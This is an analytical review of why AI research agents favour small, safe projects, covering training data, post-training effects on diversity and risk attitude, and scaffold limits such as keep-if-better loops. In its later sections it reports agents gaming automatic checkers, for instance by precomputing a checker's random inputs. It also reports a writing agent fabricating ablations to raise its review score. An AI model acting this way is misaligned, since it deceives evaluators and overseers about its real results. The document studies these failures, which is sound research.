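The cleanest test would vary the training text and hold everything else fixed. A research group could train several copies of one model from scratch. One copy would train on papers in their natural proportions, another would get papers with new questions ten times as often, and a third would also get records of abandoned projects. All copies would go through the same post-training and work in the same scaffold with the same seed papers. If imitation is the main cause, the second copy should propose new questions far more often than the first. If the rate hardly changes, the main cause is something else. Giving some papers more weight is better than removing the ordinary ones, because a model trained without ordinary papers might be worse at research in general.

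*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) uses part of this design. It gave ten open-weight models from four families the same papers in the same order and collected 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. The main comparison used models from 2025 and papers from 2026, so the models had probably not seen the papers in training. But the families differ in architecture and post-training as well as in training text, and any of these could cause a difference between them. Jiang and colleagues and the experiment with 12 models also compared finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of training text either.

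An easier test would compare fields. If agents imitate the typical paper, they should ask new questions more often in fields where people do. Tang and Yang have no rates of new questions for human papers, so their data can't show whether agents follow each field's practice. Labelling a sample of human papers by the same rules would provide these rates, if the labels were more reliable than Tang and Yang's.

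## Whether post-training makes models cautious planners

Another possible cause is post-training, which usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people or another model prefer. In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, it attempts problems such as mathematics exercises and gets a reward only when its final answer is correct.

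The hypothesis is that post-training teaches a model to favour plans that it is sure to finish and that people are sure to approve. A rater who compares two research plans may prefer the one that sounds certain to work. Under a pass-or-fail rule, an ambitious attempt that gets halfway earns no more than submitting nothing. A model trained this way might propose a small change even when its prompt asks for a major contribution.

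In pass-or-fail training, the developer supplies the problem, so the model never chooses between an easy problem and a hard one. It can learn which approach to a given problem is most likely to pass, but this account also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model will choose problems the same way.

### Risk aversion and its lookalike

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with a higher expected value. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe project worth 4 and a risky one with a 50% chance of being worth 10 and a 50% chance of being worth nothing. The risky project has an expected value of 5, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. A risk-averse agent acts as if each extra unit of value mattered less than the one before, for example by using the square root of the value as its utility. The safe project then has a utility of 2 and the risky one an expected utility of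 0.5 × √10, or 1.58, so the agent takes the safe project. It would prefer any sure amount above 2.5 (the square of 1.58) to the gamble, and economists call 2.5 the gamble's certainty equivalent.

Choosing the safe project doesn't prove risk aversion, though. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choice if it put the risky project's chance of success at 30%, because the project's expected value would then be only 3.

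| Chance the agent assigns to success | Expected value | Risk-neutral choice | Expected square-root utility | Risk-averse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | Safe | 0.95 | Safe |
| 50% | 5 | Risky | 1.58 | Safe |
| 70% | 7 | Risky | 2.21 | Risky |

The two agents choose differently only when they estimate the chance of success at between 40% and 63%, so testing for risk aversion requires knowing the agent's estimate. Before a research agent chooses a project, someone could ask it to estimate each candidate's chance of success and value, then compare its choice with those estimates. An agent that estimates 50% and still takes the safe project is risk-averse. If it estimates 30% but projects of that kind succeed half the time, it is too pessimistic, and better forecasts would change its choices without a change in its attitude to risk. Telling these cases apart requires running enough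 of the projects to learn how often they succeed.

### Safe choices from rewards alone

The invented tweak (a 60% chance of success) and ambitious project (5%) showed that a reward for success alone favours the safer choice, even for a risk-neutral agent. Training on such a reward can build the same preference into a model. Developers commonly add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With that penalty, the ideal result of the training is

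new probability of an output = old probability × exp(average reward / *β*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

where a larger *β* means a stronger penalty. Suppose the model originally proposed ambitious projects 20% of the time, the reward is 1 for a success, and *β* is 0.25. The tweak's share is multiplied by exp(2.4), about 11, and the ambitious project's share by exp(0.2), about 1.2. After rescaling, the model proposes ambitious projects less than 3% of the time. The penalty preserves some variety. Without it, even a tiny difference in average reward would lead the model to produce only the better-paid output.

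*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes much of the narrowing in post-trained models generally to training that maximises average reward over finished outputs, and argues that the narrowing persists even when developers tune the penalties carefully. If that is right, a post-trained model could look cautious without being averse to risk. The remedy would then be to reward ambitious successes according to their value, because training the model to tolerate risk would not address the cause.

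### Less variety after post-training

Some developers release a base model, the version before post-training, along with its post-trained versions. Researchers can then compare models that share an architecture and pre-training data, which was not possible in the comparisons of finished models from different companies. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on stories that begin "Once upon a time". In every model family it tested, the post-trained models wrote much less varied stories than the base models, and the loss of variety was mostly greater in larger models.

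*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared three post-trained versions of one base model to find which stage of training reduces diversity. On average over 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the version meant for long reasoning and 38% in the version meant for ordinary instructions. The third version, which went straight to reinforcement learning, kept a median of 94%. So in this family of models, imitating example answers narrowed the output far more than training on rewards did. The study suggests that the reasoning version lost so much diversity because its examples came from only two teacher models.

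This is evidence against blaming pass-or-fail rewards, though other findings conflict with it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports from earlier studies that rewarding only the final answer raises accuracy but significantly reduces the diversity of the model's attempts. Part of this loss is harmless, because there are fewer ways to be right than to be wrong. The reasoning version kept 36% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems, where it got 92% right, and 54% on geometry problems, where it got half right.

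Preference training seems to narrow models further. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. They asked each model to simulate many people, who named the colour they associated with a word or judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The simulated people generally varied less in models with preference training, although one pair based on Google's Gemma was an exception in some settings. In the similarity task, preference training lowered by about 8 percentage points the estimated probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of a word. Among real people, that probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians.

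However, Murthy and colleagues mostly measured the effect of adding preference training to a model that already follows instructions, rather than the effect of post-training as a whole. Four of their five comparison models had already gone through some fine-tuning. The fifth, the base version of Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that they had to leave it out.

None of these results concern caution directly, since a model could lose all its variety and settle on a single bold idea. For the hypothesis to hold, the ideas that survive post-training must also be the safer ones, and only one of these studies has evidence about the direction of the change. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. In a hiding game, the opponent knew the probability of each of the model's moves,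 so the best strategy was to be unpredictable. The larger base model's win rate was 51 percentage points above its loss rate. For the post-trained versions of the same size, the difference ranged from 6 points above to 38 below.

West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by the larger base model and two of its post-trained versions in four contests, on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, with 15 poems in each. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality in all four contests and never won for pleasantness. The readers' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who rate a model's answers judge them the way these readers judged poems, preference training would push the model away from originality and toward answers that are easy to like. Four contests is a small sample, though,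 and people who judge research plans may value originality more than casual readers of poetry do.

The result for stories also doesn't fully hold for research ideas. In Tang and Yang's study, the larger open models produced broader ideas than the smaller ones, although the models came from different families.

### Risk attitudes before and after

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) claim in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* that post-training makes models more risk-averse in financial decisions. They fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B, an open model, on sets of about 60 question-and-answer pairs each that taught it to be harmless, helpful or honest. They then asked every version 180 times whether, as an investor, it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The original mostly answered risk-neutral, while the version trained on all three sets answered risk-averse 98% of the time. That version also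 put more money into Treasury notes and less into shares. Telling the fine-tuned models to be risk-loving did not fully reverse the shift.

This shows that a little training on good conduct can also change a model's answers to financial questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model now weighs risks differently. The training pairs included refusals of dangerous requests, and a model that has just learned to sound careful may well describe itself as a careful investor.

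Their main investment question also can't measure how risk-averse a model is. The model has $10 and can put any part of it into an asset that doubles the money or loses it all, with equal chances. On average the asset returns exactly the amount invested, so a risk-neutral investor has no reason to prefer investing to keeping the money. The question can identify a risk-loving model, which would invest everything, but any risk-averse model should invest nothing, whether its aversion is mild or extreme. The answer therefore can't show how much expected value the model would give up for safety, which is what matters in the choice between a tweak and an ambitious project.

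In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) found a much smaller difference. They gave base models and their post-trained versions a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt to take risks | Prompt to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 |
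| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 |

With a neutral prompt, the post-trained models scored 2 to 4 points lower than the base models, but all four scores fall in the test's "average" band. The larger effect of post-training was that the models more closely followed instructions to take either more or less risk. This conflicts with the persistent caution that Ouyang and colleagues found, perhaps because their training pairs were few and one-sided. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt asking for boldness should affect a post-trained model more than a base model.

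An "average" score on this test is not risk-neutral either. One question offers a choice of $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. A risk-neutral player would take the last option because it has the highest expected value, $5,000, but the test counts it as the most risk-loving answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried to fit the models' choices between pairs of lotteries with standard utility functions, such as the square root. The best function predicted 94% of post-trained Llama's choices but only 70% of the base model's. For Qwen the figures were 83% and 75%. For a model trained to reason at length, the type closest to those in current research agents, the best fit was 60%, when guessing would get about 50%. So base and reasoning models may have no consistent level of risk aversion. Post-training on instructions may give a model a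 consistent attitude to risk rather than make an existing one more cautious.

Developers can deliberately train a model to have a particular attitude toward risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 toward two specified degrees of risk aversion, and the models reproduced them precisely in choices they had not seen in training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shifted the risk attitudes of Qwen and Gemma models using written descriptions of the desired character. Its more ordinary training baselines changed the same measures far less, which again suggests that fine-tuning does not automatically make models very cautious.

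Only one of these studies separates what a model believes from what it chooses. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six recent models and 100 people on flying a drone in wind, sorting emergency patients and investing money. The model first stated how dangerous the situation was, on a scale from 0 to 1, then chose an action from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). Sun and colleagues fitted a curve *E*(*x*) for the average action at each stated level of danger *x*, and took the area under it as the model's risk attitude:

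attitude = ∫₀¹ *E*(*x*) d*x*

The score compares actions at the same stated danger, so a model does not get a low score just for acting cautiously when it believes the situation is dangerous. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive drone pilot and the most conservative on the other two tasks. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's.

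The same method would suit research agents, with the chance of failure in place of danger. But Sun and colleagues didn't test base models, so they can't say whether post-training narrowed the range. The method may also miss some caution that appears in a model's stated beliefs. If training has taught a model to describe every situation as dangerous, its score will look normal even though it acts timidly.

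### From lotteries to research plans

The probabilities and prizes in a lottery are given, but a researcher has to estimate both, so a model could choose well between lotteries and still misjudge research projects. Even with lotteries, models don't always answer according to the expected value. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The probability halves each time the prize doubles, so every possible length of the game adds the same amount to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) had models calculate the expected value before saying what they would pay to play. At each of two temperature settings, 23 of 28 answers were still finite, with medians of $10 and $20. People also bid small amounts for this game, so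 the models may have been repeating the usual human answer without weighing any risk.

Risk attitudes also depend on what is at stake. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares plain gambles with gambles that have consequences attached. In one set of five comparisons, adding consequences reliably lowered Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent in four, meaning the model would accept a smaller sure amount in place of the gamble. A test with play money may therefore underestimate how cautious a model is when the outcome matters.

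The biggest difference is that a research project involves a series of decisions, while a lottery involves only one. An agent with six days can spend half a day on a bold idea, look at the first results, and still have time to switch to a safe one. Because it can drop the bold idea early, even a risk-averse agent risks little by trying it. Its caution may then show up in how soon it gives up, which a test that records only its first choice would not measure.

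### Two research questions and six days

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues recorded the whole series of decisions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and had researchers who had worked on the original papers grade the result. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into parts and controlled by editing its weights. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because its data have changed.

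Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, plus separate credit for GPUs. The agents were given their questions, so the experiment tests ambition within a project, not the choice of problem. Both agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In pilot runs, agents had committed to an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. They still committed early. The personality agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but stopped after 5 hours, when a quick test of the first method gave some positive results. It had hoped to show that a trained trait would transfer to behaviour outside the training, but dropped this after one early test found no effect. The other agent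 considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could work. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first 10 hours.

They also left most of the money unspent. The personality agent used just over a third of its $3,000 and the other used about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what was left. Neither was satisfied with its paper. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision, and the two research agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

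Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another, and began to scale up a candidate only when little remained. Like the first agent, it reported a negative finding from experiments that were too small. It did find a dataset with a real shift, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

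The contrast in spending is less informative than it looks, because in the repeat the surrounding program restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left, so it could not have finished early as the first two did. The repeat does show poor pacing, and the same weak experiments from a different model and scaffold.

### Why the agents gave up early

Kirgis and colleagues found that each agent began with its most ambitious and novel hypothesis, and the researchers who graded the papers thought the early ideas were reasonable and interesting. Late in the run, after a deadline extension, the personality agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. Starting with the boldest idea rules out the possibility that post-training stops a model from proposing anything bold. It doesn't rule out risk aversion, because an agent can easily drop an idea later.

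The weak early tests explain more. Suppose an agent gives a bold idea a 20% chance of being right. It runs a small experiment that would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and would report a false one 5% of the time. If the result is negative, the chance that the idea is right is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

so the experiment has barely changed the odds. With a larger experiment that detects a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance to about 3%. If the bold idea is worth 10 and the fallback is worth 1, a risk-neutral agent should carry on after the small experiment, since 0.16 × 10 is 1.6, and stop after the large one. An agent that treats the small experiment as if it were the large one stops in both cases.

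A risk-averse agent with square-root utility would also stop after the small experiment, so the decision to stop doesn't show whether an agent dislikes risk or misreads its evidence. An agent that reads its evidence correctly but dislikes risk would drop the idea and say in its paper that the question remains open. The tabular-data agent instead concluded from a few failed attempts that its approach could not work, which Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called "proof by example". This suggests that the agent misread weak evidence. But Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed, so the agent may have made a strong negative claim in order to finish.

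The personality agent's early stop doesn't fit this explanation as well, because the agent dropped its other two methods after a positive result. The hypothesis about rewards for completion predicts that an agent will stop looking once something works. The agent had more than four days left, so a hard deadline doesn't explain the stop.

Risk aversion is a poor explanation for the unspent money. The credit was worth nothing to the agents after the deadline, so even a very cautious planner had almost no reason not to run another experiment. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human writing how much work fits into an hour, and don't recognise that they can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. PostTrainBench, which asks agents to raise the scores of small models within a fixed time, provides some support for this. Its developers had to prompt GPT-5.5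 to continue each time it stopped early. Further tries could only help, so the agent probably wasn't stopping to avoid risk. Post-training could still be responsible if it has rewarded models for finishing and never for using the time available.

These readings rest on five runs, including two pilots, with two research questions. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause, and their candidates include a lack of creativity and a tendency to settle on a belief too early. No one ran a base model, which would probably be unable to complete such a project, so the experiment can't show what post-training contributed. But fairly little work could settle part of the disagreement. The agents kept their code, so someone could rerun the tests that led them to drop their ambitious targets, this time with enough data to detect a realistic effect. If several of those targets worked,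 the agents' misreading of the evidence would explain much of their retreat. If the targets failed again, the agents were right to drop them but should have used the remaining days to look for a better idea instead of adding caveats.

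## Starter code, fixed metrics and short budgets

Training data and post-training influence which ideas a model proposes, but the scaffold determines which of them can become projects, and it can restrict the agent to small ones. Suppose a loop lets the agent edit one file, scores every edit with one number and stops each run after five minutes. Even a leading human scientist could not use that loop to test whether the number measures anything useful, or to study an effect that takes a week to appear.

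### Starter code

The first AI Scientist came with several pieces of starter code, which *The AI Scientist* (2024) calls templates. One is for studying grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to solve problems it has not seen, long after it has learned its training examples. The code generates four sets of problems in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock) and trains a small network on each. It reports the losses and the number of training steps the network needed to solve every unseen problem.

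The developers considered this template more open-ended than their others, which were mainly about improving a score. The papers they highlight still follow the template's program closely. One compares ways of setting the network's initial weights, another adds altered copies of the training examples, and a third relates grokking to how briefly the trained model can be described. In each, the agent changed an input or added a measurement and looked at when grokking happened. Testing whether grokking also occurs in language models would have required a different program.

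The developers chose which papers to show, but most of the ideas Beel and colleagues got from their film-rating template also just added a standard technique to the starter code.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a version of the system without human-written templates, which had limited its autonomy and required human work for each new topic. The agent now writes its own code and improves it through a tree search, which develops several versions of a program and continues from the best ones. A question no longer has to fit an existing program, but the agent still tests later hypotheses on whichever code performed best, and each run still has a one-hour limit. The two versions also differ in how they generate ideas and how they search, so comparing their papers would not isolate the effect of removing the templates.

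### A baseline paper and a score of 5.75

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, instead gave their agent more to start from. They liken the agent to a new student whose supervisor hands over a paper to improve. It receives a published paper with its source text and code, lists the paper's limitations, and proposes ways to remove them. Once it has a working implementation, it gets up to 50 rounds of changes to beat the original method, and stops as soon as one version does.

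They then compared the resulting papers with papers from other systems on a scale from 1 to 10. Contribution has its own scale from 1 to 4.

| System | Starting point | Papers | Contribution | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | Starter code | 10 | 1.83 | 3.30 |
| AI Scientist, second version | A general idea | 3 | 1.58 | 2.75 |
| AI Researcher | 15–20 existing papers | 7 | 1.79 | 3.25 |
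| Jr. AI Scientist | One paper and its code | 3 | 2.75 | 5.75 |

All these scores come from DeepReviewer, a 14-billion-parameter language model trained to review papers as human experts do, and no person scored the papers. Miyai and colleagues also picked their three papers by hand from 18, one for each of three baseline papers. The mean of all 18 was 5.30, so selection explains only a small part of the lead. A better coding agent may explain more, since Jr. AI Scientist used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, which could work on much larger programs than the earlier systems handled. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

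Automated evaluation can favour an agent that stays close to a baseline. Jr. AI Scientist inherits a problem that reviewers at a leading venue have already accepted as worthwhile, along with a bibliography, a model for its related-work section, a standard test and a result to beat. It keeps working until it beats that result, so its papers usually have a success to report. An agent that starts from a general idea has to supply all of this itself, and a reviewer will probably mark it down for whatever is missing. DeepReviewer also gave extensions of the baseline papers the highest score for contribution, although people had chosen the problems. Developers who used such scores to choose between scaffolds would tend to keep the ones that tie the agent to an existing paper.

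Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, where other AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave less favorable reviews. These reviewers found limited improvement over the baselines, moderate novelty and an incremental contribution, and the conference rejected the papers. Miyai and colleagues accept the criticism and consider some incremental progress inevitable in a system designed to extend a baseline. They think more innovative ideas would probably need human help at the ideation stage.

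DeepReviewer cannot check a paper's claims against its code and results. For one baseline, Miyai and colleagues read two papers that had scored higher than the one they selected, and found more invented numbers and claims in them than in the selected paper. During development, when an AI reviewer requested more ablations, the writing agent often made them up, and its review score rose.

Miyai and colleagues limited the projects before the agent began by choosing baseline papers that needed few GPU hours, so that an academic laboratory could run the experiments. Two of the three methods involve no training. The team then tried about ten ideas per baseline to find one that worked, which takes far fewer resources than looking for an important one.

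### The keep-if-better loop

A fixed metric restricts an agent more tightly than a template does. Karpathy's autoresearch program has the agent improve the training of a small language model on one graphics processor. A guide to its code, titled *Autoresearch*, describes the cycle:

1. The agent reads a file of instructions.
2. It thinks of a change that might help, such as giving the network ten layers.
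3. It edits the training program.
4. It saves the edited version.
5. It trains the model for five minutes.
6. It reads the score, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. Lower is better.
7. If the score has improved, the change stays. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version.
8. It starts again.

The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes a ten-and-a-half-hour session that improved the score by 2.82%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update). Smaller gains came from using nine layers and adjusting a constant in how the model represents word positions.

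Throughout such a session, the question is how to make this model predict this text better after five minutes of training. The motivation *m* never changes and the agent can only vary the method *s*, so it could still find a new method but not a new question. An explanation of why a method works would not change the score, so the agent would have to discard it.

It is also a poor way to find larger changes to the method. Suppose the current score is 1.000 and an agent replaces a central part of the network. The new part needs different settings, which take time to find, so the first ten runs are worse than the original. A second agent tries only small tweaks, and one in five succeeds, lowering the score by 0.001.

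| Run | Score with the structural change | Score with small tweaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.048 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1.028 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 1.003 | 0.998 |
| 11 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.953 | 0.996 |

After 20 runs, the structural change would have gained about twelve times as much as the tweaks. But under the keep-if-better rule, the agent keeps a change only if the first run lowers the score. The first run raises it from 1.000 to 1.048, so the agent restores the old version and never does runs 2 to 20. It would do this even if the score after run 20 were going to be 0.5 instead of 0.953.

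An obvious fix is to give each structural change eleven runs before abandoning it. If one in ten such changes works, finding it takes nine failures of eleven runs each plus 20 runs for the success, or 119 runs. The gain is 0.047, while tweaks would gain about 0.024 in the same number of runs. If only one in twenty works, the search takes 229 runs and gains about as much as tweaks would. Below that rate, tweaks gain more as long as useful ones remain. The keep-if-better rule is therefore sensible when structural changes rarely work, but an agent that never gives one more than a single run can't find out how often they do.

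The rule would hinder a stronger model less if the model could guess suitable settings on the first attempt. Some loops prevent this by allowing only one change at a time, which also means they miss pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improve them together.

### A hundred experiments in one loop

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows one agent through about a hundred experiments of this kind, over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU hours. The agent tried to improve an unusual image classifier by changing one thing at a time and reverting any change that did not beat the current best. On the first dataset, CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 26.9 percentage points, and the agent's first change accounted for 79.5% of that gain. In the last 29 experiments of the first phase, only six changes succeeded, with an average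 gain of 0.17 points. The agent kept proposing plausible variations and never concluded by itself that they had run out.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small steps to the workflow. Their main evidence comes from after the first phase, when they kept the same underlying model but gave the agent access to the literature, explicitly permitted code changes and asked for proposals grounded in earlier papers. The share of experiments that changed the code, rather than just its settings, rose from 5% (2 of 42) to 76% (16 of 21).

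This is good evidence that tools and instructions affect what an agent tries, but it reveals little about the keep-if-better rule, which stayed the same throughout. The new experiments were larger in one sense, but their ideas were still incremental, because the agent adapted mechanisms from published papers to its classifier. The average gain from a successful change also fell from 0.29 to 0.19 points, excluding the first successful change. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that they changed several things at once and did only one run.

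Part of the caution seems to come from the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it went back to small changes for several experiments, although the instructions allowed another bold attempt. In the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet dataset, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation on its current best design. The agent was free to try something bolder under the rule, which would only have reverted the attempt if it failed.

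Past successes may also make an agent's choices worse. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a "confidence cliff", in which an agent becomes more committed to its choice of what to try next as its successes accumulate, while that choice becomes less reliable.

### What a time limit rules out

A short run can completely miss grokking, in which a network starts to solve unseen problems long after it has learned its training examples. Suppose a network learns its examples after 2,000 steps, starts to solve unseen problems after 50,000, and trains at 100 steps per second. The improvement would begin after a little over eight minutes. With a five-minute limit, every run would end at 30,000 steps, and the agent would never learn that the improvement occurs. The AI Scientist could study grokking because the arithmetic problems are tiny and its experiments could last up to two hours.

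A time limit excludes several other kinds of question as well:

- **Effects of size.** Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same text takes roughly ten times as long. An agent whose runs must finish within an hour can't study behaviour that first appears in a model needing a day.
- **Methods that start slowly.** One method may score better after five minutes and another after five hours. A loop of five-minute runs will always choose the first. The halved batch size in the session that adlrocha describes may be a case of this, because smaller batches let the model make more updates in five minutes, and that advantage could shrink in a longer run.
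- **Small differences between noisy results.** To detect a difference half as large as the random variation between runs, a researcher needs about 63 runs of each version for an 80% chance of success. That is ten and a half hours of five-minute runs, or more than five days of one-hour runs.

Short budgets should count against small tweaks, because their effects are the hardest to establish. But if the loop accepts any improvement after a single run, the agent can collect tweaks without ever showing that they work.

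Findings from small experiments may also fail to carry over to larger ones. When Safdar and Saadeldin moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes instead of 10, and to a model almost four times as large, three of the agent's earlier decisions turned out to be wrong. Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 on CIFAR-100. The agent rechecked the settings it had carried over only because a person told it to, and re-tuning them took several experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin caution that the training procedures also differed, so size alone may not explain the reversals.

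More time lets an agent take on larger questions but doesn't ensure that it will. In Safdar and Saadeldin's longest run, which lasted about six days, the agent still mostly refined its best design. Fujimura's first agent used 12 minutes of its three hours. FARS was already under a computing limit when it was looking for research directions, so we can't tell from its papers whether it would have used a larger budget for larger questions.

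### Thirty-six tasks with a fixed goal

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence on how agents work toward a given score. The study tested seven models on 36 tasks, which included training models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and writing fast code for graphics processors. For each task, the agent received a working but deliberately poor program and had between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. An automatic checker scored the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting program and an expert's solution. Every model tried every task three times, and Li and colleagues analysed the best of the three attempts, which gave 252 solutions.

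Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these solutions into eight categories, using the code changes, the version history and the agent's journal.

| Category | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Changed only numerical settings | Chose a different image resolution and training length |
| Training signal or data | Changed what a model learns from or how it earns rewards | Added datasets and gave partial credit for answers |
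| Algorithm swap | Replaced a naive method with one textbook method | Gave a search engine an index of which documents contain each word |
| Stacking | Combined several known techniques | Built the same index and added about a dozen known speed-ups |
| Search and hard-code | Searched for an answer and wrote it into the program | Stored a list of the bits to flip to disable an image classifier |
| Evaluation shortcut | Exploited the checker | Recreated the checker's random inputs in advance and looked up the answers |
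| Novel approach | Went outside the usual methods for the task | See below |
| Other | Produced something incomplete or unclassifiable | – |

Stacking was the largest category for every model, with 111 solutions (44.0%) in total. Another 16 (6.3%) used evaluation shortcuts, and GPT-5.5 produced half of them. Only three solutions (1.2%) were novel, so when the agents departed from the usual methods, they were about five times as likely to exploit the checker as to find a new approach.

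Three is probably an undercount. The instructions told Opus 4.8 to choose an ordinary category whenever it was unsure, and to consider it worse to label standard work new than to miss new work. People then reviewed only the solutions it had marked as novel, so their review could lower the count but not raise it. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.4%, even if the solutions were independent. The range is probably wider because seven models worked on the same tasks, so their solutions are not independent.

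The test was lenient in another respect, because an approach only had to be unusual for its task. Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things moved and shifting the pixels accordingly, a principle long used in video compression. GLM-5.2 designed a circuit for comparing numbers that needs no spare bits, and LongCat-2.0 found a few bits in one type of layer whose corruption disables an image classifier. All three agents used familiar components, so Li and colleagues attribute the novelty to seeing the problem differently. The three models came from different parts of the overall ranking, and the top model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced none of the novel solutions. Three cases are too few, though, to conclude that novelty is unrelated to ability.

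These tasks reward only the score. It makes sense to speed up a search engine with the standard index, since a new method that ran no faster would earn nothing extra. Li and colleagues did not classify the experts' solutions, which may also consist mostly of known techniques. The tasks come from an existing benchmark, AutoLab, which sets each task's goal, so the results show how agents search for a better score but not which problems they would have chosen.

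### Changing the scaffold around the same model

Li and colleagues also ran three of the models in different scaffolds, keeping the tasks and time limits the same. They compared Claude Code, the scaffold for all the main runs, with each model's own coding program and with the open-source OpenCode. A model's best score out of three attempts never differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. Average scores changed somewhat more. Kimi K2.7 Code's average rose by 0.055 in its own program and GPT-5.5's rose by 0.019, mostly because their results became more consistent.

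Changing the general-purpose coding tool hardly affects the best result an agent can reach. But all three scaffolds gave the agent the same starting program, checker and number of hours, so comparing them can't show how those restrictions affect the results. The report of novel approaches covers only the Claude Code runs.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues let Opus 4.8 redesign the scaffold. Opus 4.8 monitored LongCat-2.0 on three tasks that involved speeding up software, and revised LongCat-2.0's standing instructions and automatic reminders over four rounds. The new scaffold instructed the agent to work out what the checker rewards, to try a larger structural change when the score stopped rising, and to protect its best version from late mistakes. After every five saved versions, the agent was also reminded to check whether progress had stalled.

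| Where they tested the new scaffold | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The three tasks used to design it | +0.12 |
| Other software-speed tasks, same model | +0.06 |
| Software-speed tasks, with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Unrelated kinds of task | No clear gain |

On one task, after the reminder, the agent switched from refining a Python program to rewriting it in C, a much faster language, and the score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The rewrite was a larger change than the agent had been making, and of a kind that a keep-if-better loop discourages, but it was also a standard way to speed up a program. A scaffold can thus push an agent beyond small refinements without leading it to a new idea, and the instruction to find out what the checker rewards ties the agent more closely to the fixed score.

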